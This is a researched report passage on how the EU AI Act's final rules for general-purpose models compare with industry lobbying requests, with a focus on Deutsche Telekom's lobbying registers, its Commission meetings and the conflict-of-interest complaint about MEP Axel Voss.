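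The idea of leaving the details to a later body also came up in the trilogue. Mangin reports in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* that Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, said on 15 November that handing the subject to a future AI council might unblock the talks but was "not the desired scenario". Verfassungsblog (2023) published a commentary that criticised the three governments' plan more sharply, describing it as a declaration of lofty principles with no outside check and no penalty for ignoring them. That criticism does not apply directly to the open letter, whose signatories had asked for a regulator.

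### The final rules

The political agreement of December 2023 kept binding rules and the two tiers. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models.

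Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and evaluate them, including by trying to provoke failures. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that is about 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Doubling both numbers gives 2.4 × 10^25, well above it.

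The threshold meets part of DIGITALEUROPE's objection, because a developer can count or estimate how much computation it uses. The doubt about whether the threshold would last was better founded, because computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. The Act therefore allows the Commission to change the threshold and to designate models below it.

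| Point in dispute | Requests in 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for models as such | Bitkom opposed them in principle; the open letter wanted broad principles only | Adopted |
| Information for companies downstream | Bitkom, BDI and ERT wanted it, to different extents | Required, with an exemption for most open-source models |
| Assessing and reducing risks | Bitkom wanted this deleted; BDI wanted it limited to known risks | Required only for models with systemic risk |
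| Reducing energy use | Bitkom and BDI opposed the duty | Dropped, but providers must document consumption |
| Summary of training data | Bitkom and BDI wanted it deleted | Required, and not only for copyrighted material |
| Stricter tier for the most capable models | BDI, MEDEF and DIGITALEUROPE opposed it | Adopted |
| Expert body at EU level | The open letter asked for one | AI Office inside the Commission, advised by independent experts |

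This is a fairly good result for a company in Deutsche Telekom's position. It gets a right to information from most developers whose models it builds into its own systems, while the most expensive duties fall on a few very large developers. The information must cover the model's capabilities, its limits and the origin of its training data, but the Act's list for downstream companies does not include the evaluation results that ERT had asked for. The right also does not cover companies that only deploy a finished system, which have to get their information from the system's provider.

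A company that adapts a model rarely becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

The open letter's influence on this outcome is hard to establish. The final text places lighter requirements on most models than Parliament's version did, but the German, French and Italian governments had pushed for that too, and accounts from the time attribute the pressure to the start-ups Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

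### What Höttges has said since

No later remark by Höttges about the foundation model rules has been found. His reported complaints have mostly concerned other regulation. At an event in Berlin, he blamed EU antitrust rules for hindering AI and data networks and called for larger European technology companies, according to Devdiscourse's *EU Antitrust Regulations Stifle AI Innovation, Says Deutsche Telekom CEO*. Communications Today reports that, when presenting the outlook for 2026, he objected that "hundreds of authorities" already oversaw Europe's digital industry and that Brussels was planning more regulation. His reported complaint closest to the letter is in TelcoTitans' undated *DT's Höttges swings for extra AI gains*, which describes him "railing against excessive bureaucracy" in AI at Digital X, his company's business event.

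Höttges had an obvious opportunity to discuss the Act again at the Hannover Messe in April 2026. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had used the fair to call for freeing industrial AI from the EU's "overly restrictive straitjacket", according to The Star, and Busch criticised the law there too. Judging by T-Systems' *Progress happens where AI and sovereignty come together* (2026), Höttges's speech on 20 April was about infrastructure, 6G and industrial AI. He said that Germany had what it needed to lead and urged companies to redesign their processes for AI. Neither this account nor Deutsche Telekom's *Hanover Trade Fair 2026* (2026) mentions the AI Act. Both are company summaries, so he may have mentioned it briefly, but it was evidently not what his company wanted to publicise.

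A plausible reason for that is commercial. Deutsche Telekom now sells computing power with the promise that it operates to European standards and keeps customers in control of their data, and attacking European rules would fit awkwardly with that offer. Höttges may still hold his 2023 objection, which concerned a draft that was changed before it became law. In September 2026, he warned of a "skepticism bubble" around AI, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Digital X 2026* (2026), but that was a complaint about attitudes to the technology and does not show what he thinks of the Act.

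## Lobbying in Brussels: register entries, meetings and the Axel Voss complaint

Public registers show that Deutsche Telekom declared AI as a lobbying interest while the AI Act was under negotiation, but they contain almost nothing about what the company asked for. They help with the question of whether it lobbied on the Act itself, which an association paper and a chief executive's signature leave open.

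### The entry in the Transparency Register

LobbyFacts' *Deutsche Telekom* (2024) reproduces the company's entry in the EU's Transparency Register as of 17 December 2024. Two campaign groups run LobbyFacts, but the data come from the official register. Deutsche Telekom declared that it spent between 1.75 million and 2 million euros on EU lobbying in 2023. It had seven lobbyists, five working full time, one half time and one a tenth of the week, or 5.6 full-time equivalents. Five people held passes to the European Parliament. The company paid a consultancy, eutop, between 200,000 and 299,999 euros in 2023.

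The entry lists ETNO, GSMA, Bitkom and BDI among the company's memberships, along with research bodies such as the Centre for European Policy Studies. It also lists ERT, which shows that the company was linked to that forum by December 2024, but not whether it was at the time of ERT's letter on foundation models a year earlier.

In its register entry, Deutsche Telekom said "Artificial Intelligence" was one of 27 policy files it targeted. It named specific laws for some subjects, such as the Digital Markets Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, but gave only the topic for AI. This version of the entry dates from four months after the AI Act came into force, so it can't show on its own that the company lobbied on the draft.

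A complaint about Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, provides better evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) and three other campaign groups sent it in June 2023, after finding AI among the interests declared in Deutsche Telekom's register entry. The entry also declared spending of more than 2 million euros for 2022. The company was therefore declaring AI as a lobbying topic in the month the trilogue began. Its annual reports didn't include AI among their advocacy topics until 2024, so the Brussels office probably followed the subject without treating it as a priority.

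It is not possible to say how much Deutsche Telekom spent on lobbying over the AI Act, because the register does not require companies to break down their spending for each law. Dividing the 2023 total evenly among the 27 files would give 65,000 to 74,000 euros each, but nobody outside the company knows the real split, and a telecom operator probably spends more on telecom rules than on smart cities. The total also includes membership fees, so part of it paid for associations that lobbied on the Act in their own name. Deutsche Telekom's *Lobbying expenditures 2023 in accordance with applicable transparency rules* gives no such breakdown either. It lists 1,999,999 euros for the EU, the top of the register's band, and 2.27 million euros for the German parliament and federal government. The two registers define lobbying costs differently, so adding these figures could be misleading.

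One of the accredited lobbyists is the deputy head of the Brussels office. According to Informa Connect's *Valentin Steinhauer*, an undated conference profile, he covers AI, connectivity, data, cloud, network technology and sustainability, and is an alternate member of ETNO's board. Having a lobbyist on an association's board gives a company a direct way to shape its positions. But the profile describes his current posts, and he first appears in the list of Parliament passes in April 2022, months after ETNO and GSMA published their paper on the Act, so he may not have held the board role when the paper was written.

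### Meetings with the Commission

LobbyFacts lists 16 high-level meetings between Deutsche Telekom and the Commission from the Act's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force, not counting one duplicate. None of their published subjects mentions AI.

| Published subject | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Telecoms, connectivity and roaming | 8 |
| Cloud and data, including the GDPR | 3 |
| Competition and the Digital Markets Act | 1 |
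| Protection of retail investors | 1 |
| Too vague to classify | 3 |

Half of the 16 meetings were with Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, or his staff. Breton was also responsible for the AI Act, so the company had regular access to the part of the Commission in charge of it. He and his staff recorded the subjects as roaming with Ukraine, the state of the telecom market, connectivity, space policy and a European cloud alliance. AI may have come up briefly, but these records suggest that Deutsche Telekom used the meetings for other subjects.

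The three vague entries may have involved discussion of the AI Act. On 8 June 2021, seven weeks after the Act was proposed, the company discussed "Digital policy" with a member of the cabinet, or private office, of Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who oversaw Europe's digital agenda. In October 2022 it attended a meeting with Commission Vice-President Maroš Šefčovič, for which the Commission recorded only that a member of Parliament hosted it.

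The third meeting, with Anthony Whelan of President Ursula von der Leyen's cabinet, took place on 28 November 2023, less than two weeks before the political agreement on the Act. The Commission listed its subject as "to follow" and never filled it in. The date makes AI a plausible subject, but connectivity is at least as likely. Whelan's next meeting with the company, eight weeks later, was about the "future of connectivity", and the Commission was then preparing a White Paper on digital infrastructure that mattered a great deal to operators.

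The list has a larger gap at the lower levels, because until the end of 2024 the Commission published only the meetings of commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general. LobbyFacts warns that meetings with more junior staff may well have taken place. Those officials do much of the detailed work on a law like the AI Act, and a company that wanted a definition changed would have had good reason to speak to them. The list also omits meetings that ETNO or GSMA attended without Deutsche Telekom, and the company's contacts with national governments.

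### The German lobby register

Deutsche Telekom's contacts with the German government could have mattered, given the government's role in the Council and in the dispute over foundation models. The company's entry of 1 January 2024 in Germany's lobby register, the German Bundestag's *Deutsche Telekom AG* (2024), lists AI among general topics such as data protection, digital sovereignty and cybersecurity. It reports spending of about 2.65 million euros for 2022 and does not list individual laws.

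Two later versions do have such a list, but neither includes the AI Act. The German Bundestag's *Deutsche Telekom AG* (2025) lists eight legislative projects as of February 2025, on topics such as radio frequencies, fibre networks and sustainability reporting. The German Bundestag's *Deutsche Telekom AG* (2026) lists 15 as of August 2026, including a proposal to let customers post their old phones to a recycler.

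The Act's absence from the register is weak evidence that Deutsche Telekom did not lobby on it. The company's January 2024 entry had no place to list individual laws, and negotiators had already agreed on the Act by then. The register therefore has no record by law for the years when lobbying on the draft would have been most useful. The later lists do suggest that Deutsche Telekom has not treated the application of the Act in Germany as a major project, although it did register work on German laws that implement other EU rules, including those on network security and electronic evidence.

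The 2025 entry also lists Höttges among 20 people who lobby directly for the company, while the January 2024 version listed him only as a legal representative. The change may only reflect how the company fills in the form, but it is one more reason not to treat his signature on the open letter as purely private.

### Axel Voss's side jobs

No member of Parliament is known to have declared a meeting with Deutsche Telekom on the AI Act itself. The closest connection is through Voss, a German Christian Democrat who was rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee, which gave an advisory opinion to the two committees in charge of the law. He was also a shadow rapporteur in one of those two, the Civil Liberties Committee, where he negotiated for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP Group, *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks*, 2023).

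Throughout this time Voss sat on Deutsche Telekom's data protection advisory board, which he had joined by June 2019. From September 2021 he also worked as a freelancer for the law firm Bietmann, whose website listed AI among his areas of expertise. On 28 June 2023, two days before the open letter appeared, Corporate Europe Observatory, Friends of the Earth Europe, LobbyControl and Transparency International EU wrote to Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. They asked her to refer the matter to the committee that advises on the members' code of conduct.

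The groups' press release correctly put Voss's combined income from his two outside jobs at up to 6,000 euros a month. Most of it came from the law firm Bietmann. In the declaration that the complaint cites, he reported between 1,001 and 5,000 euros a month from Bietmann and between 500 and 1,000 from Deutsche Telekom. Deutsche Telekom therefore paid him at most 12,000 euros a year. Transparency International later estimated his yearly income from both jobs at 54,000 euros, according to Schickler (2024), in *Revealed*.

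One of the complaint's two further points about Deutsche Telekom concerns the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion, which proposed making the president of ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, a permanent observer on the new European Artificial Intelligence Board. Deutsche Telekom is a member of ETSI.

The other concerns two online meetings that Voss reported having with the company, on 30 August and 29 November 2021. He listed them under his work as rapporteur for an earlier, non-binding report, *Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, and gave their subject as data strategy. They were still in his online list when Corporate Europe Observatory saved a copy in February 2023, but were gone by the time of the complaint. Nobody has publicly explained why. The groups also recorded that another entry, for a meeting with a PR firm linked to Bietmann, was changed to a phone call after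 journalists asked about it. Someone was therefore editing the list, but this does not establish who removed the Deutsche Telekom meetings or why.

Voss, who worked on the Act, had also reported meetings on AI with ETNO, GSMA and Bitkom. These meetings were ordinary lobbying. Deutsche Telekom could reach him through the associations whether or not it raised the Act with him itself.

### The opinion as evidence of influence

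The observer seat for ETSI's president is the complaint's only example of a change to the AI Act that might have helped Deutsche Telekom, and it is a weak one. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) proposes eight observers, including the presidents of ETSI and the two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and the heads of the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. The observers could speak but not vote. The Act relies on technical standards, so it clearly makes sense to invite the bodies that write them. ETSI also has hundreds of members, so a seat for its president would have done very little for any single operator. The final Act instead gives all three standards bodies permanent seats in a separate advisory forum.

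Other parts of the opinion mattered more to a company like Deutsche Telekom, though their implications were mixed. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022) reports that the opinion introduced exceptions for AI in dealings between businesses, which would have suited a company that sells AI to business customers. One amendment required providers to cooperate closely with deployers and give them the information they needed, much as ETNO had wanted. Another required the Commission to order technical standards before the Act entered into force, which resembles a request from Bitkom.

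But the opinion would also have made some of the company's work harder. It expanded the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, so that where relevant they would also learn which functions used AI, who was responsible for decisions and how to object. For open-source AI, it moved the provider's duties to whoever put the system into service, which could have been expensive for a company that built a service on a free model. These passages would be hard to explain if Deutsche Telekom had dictated the text.

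The opinion was also not Voss's text alone. The committee adopted it on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to 1, and it did not bind the committees in charge. Showing that Deutsche Telekom influenced it would require evidence such as a company draft with the same wording as an amendment, or a message from the company requesting a change that Voss then proposed. No such document is public. Even a match with an association's request would prove little, because many business groups wanted similar things and a centre-right politician might have agreed with them without being paid.

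The complainants did not allege that Voss had acted to benefit his employers, writing "we do not have such evidence". They argued that his intentions did not matter, because a member who takes money from a company while negotiating a law that affects it risks a conflict of interest whatever he does. That argument is sound. Voters cannot see why a politician supports an amendment, so rules on outside income have to work without proof of motive. The sum is small beside a member's salary of about 10,000 euros a month, which weakens the suspicion that his support was bought, but a paid relationship can also make a legislator more familiar with one company's problems than with everybody else's.

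Voss had a reasonable defence under the code of conduct at the time. The code required members to disclose a conflict before speaking, voting or becoming rapporteur, but only if it was "not evident" from their declaration of interests. He had declared the Deutsche Telekom post, so anyone who checked could see the link. The defence is weaker for the law firm, because he had not named its clients. The code also required members who found they had a conflict to take steps to address it, and the complainants found no sign that Voss had recognised one.

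### The replies

Voss did not answer the groups before they published the complaint. In May 2024 he told Schickler that his paid activities were "rarely connected" to his role in Parliament. He said that when they were, he commented on completed legislation, and that this was not a conflict of interest. He told the German news agency dpa, in a report carried by European Newsroom, that the advisory board was independent, met just under four times a year and advised on applying the GDPR.

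Deutsche Telekom's *Data Privacy Advisory Board* also describes the body as independent and says that it advises the Management Board on data privacy and security, but gives it a broader remit that includes digitalisation, social developments and ethics. The page links to a position paper on Europe's digital sovereignty, so the board has taken public positions on policy as well as advising on compliance.

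AI was the board's main subject in 2024. According to Deutsche Telekom's *2024 a year dedicated to artificial intelligence*, its members discussed the company's AI strategy, tried out a legal chatbot and recommended that the company assess effects on fundamental rights in view of the AI Act. This fits badly with Voss's description of a board concerned with the GDPR. It fits his other point better, because the negotiators had settled the Act's content by the end of 2023, so the board was advising on how to apply the law rather than lobbying to change it. If anything, the recommendation would have given the company more work. It is not known what the board discussed about AI between 2021 and 2023, when Voss could still affect the text.

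The company's representatives on the board are its head of human resources and legal affairs, its general counsel and its data privacy officer. None of them works in public affairs, which supports the claim that the board is separate from lobbying. However, the separation is not complete, because the German register also lists Birgit Bohle, the head of human resources and legal affairs, as lobbying directly for the company.

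Parliament never said publicly whether it had examined the case. The complainants turned to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Complaint 2299/2023/MIK* (2024), a letter to Metsola of 20 March 2024, concerns two complaints about two members of Parliament whom it does not name. One is very probably Voss, because Corporate Europe Observatory's *NGOs condemn MEP’s side activities in complaint on conflict-of-interest risk* (2023) called the Voss complaint the organisation's second of this kind within a few months.

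Metsola had told the complainants that she could not give information about individual cases. Under the rules then in force, only the president could refer a case to the advisory committee, and she kept referrals secret to protect members from unfounded accusations. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, closed the inquiry because Parliament had since reformed those rules. Citizens can now contact the committee directly, although O'Reilly noted that Parliament had published no guidance on how to do so. Her decision dealt with Parliament's handling of the complaints and did not judge Voss's conduct.

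The reform did not ban paid side jobs. Transparency International EU's *What jobs are MEPs doing on the side* called in 2024 for members with a perceived conflict of interest to be barred from serving as rapporteur or shadow rapporteur on the law concerned, and used Voss as an example. Such a rule would have forced him to choose between the advisory board and his work on the AI Act. Deutsche Telekom still listed him as an advisory board member in June 2026.
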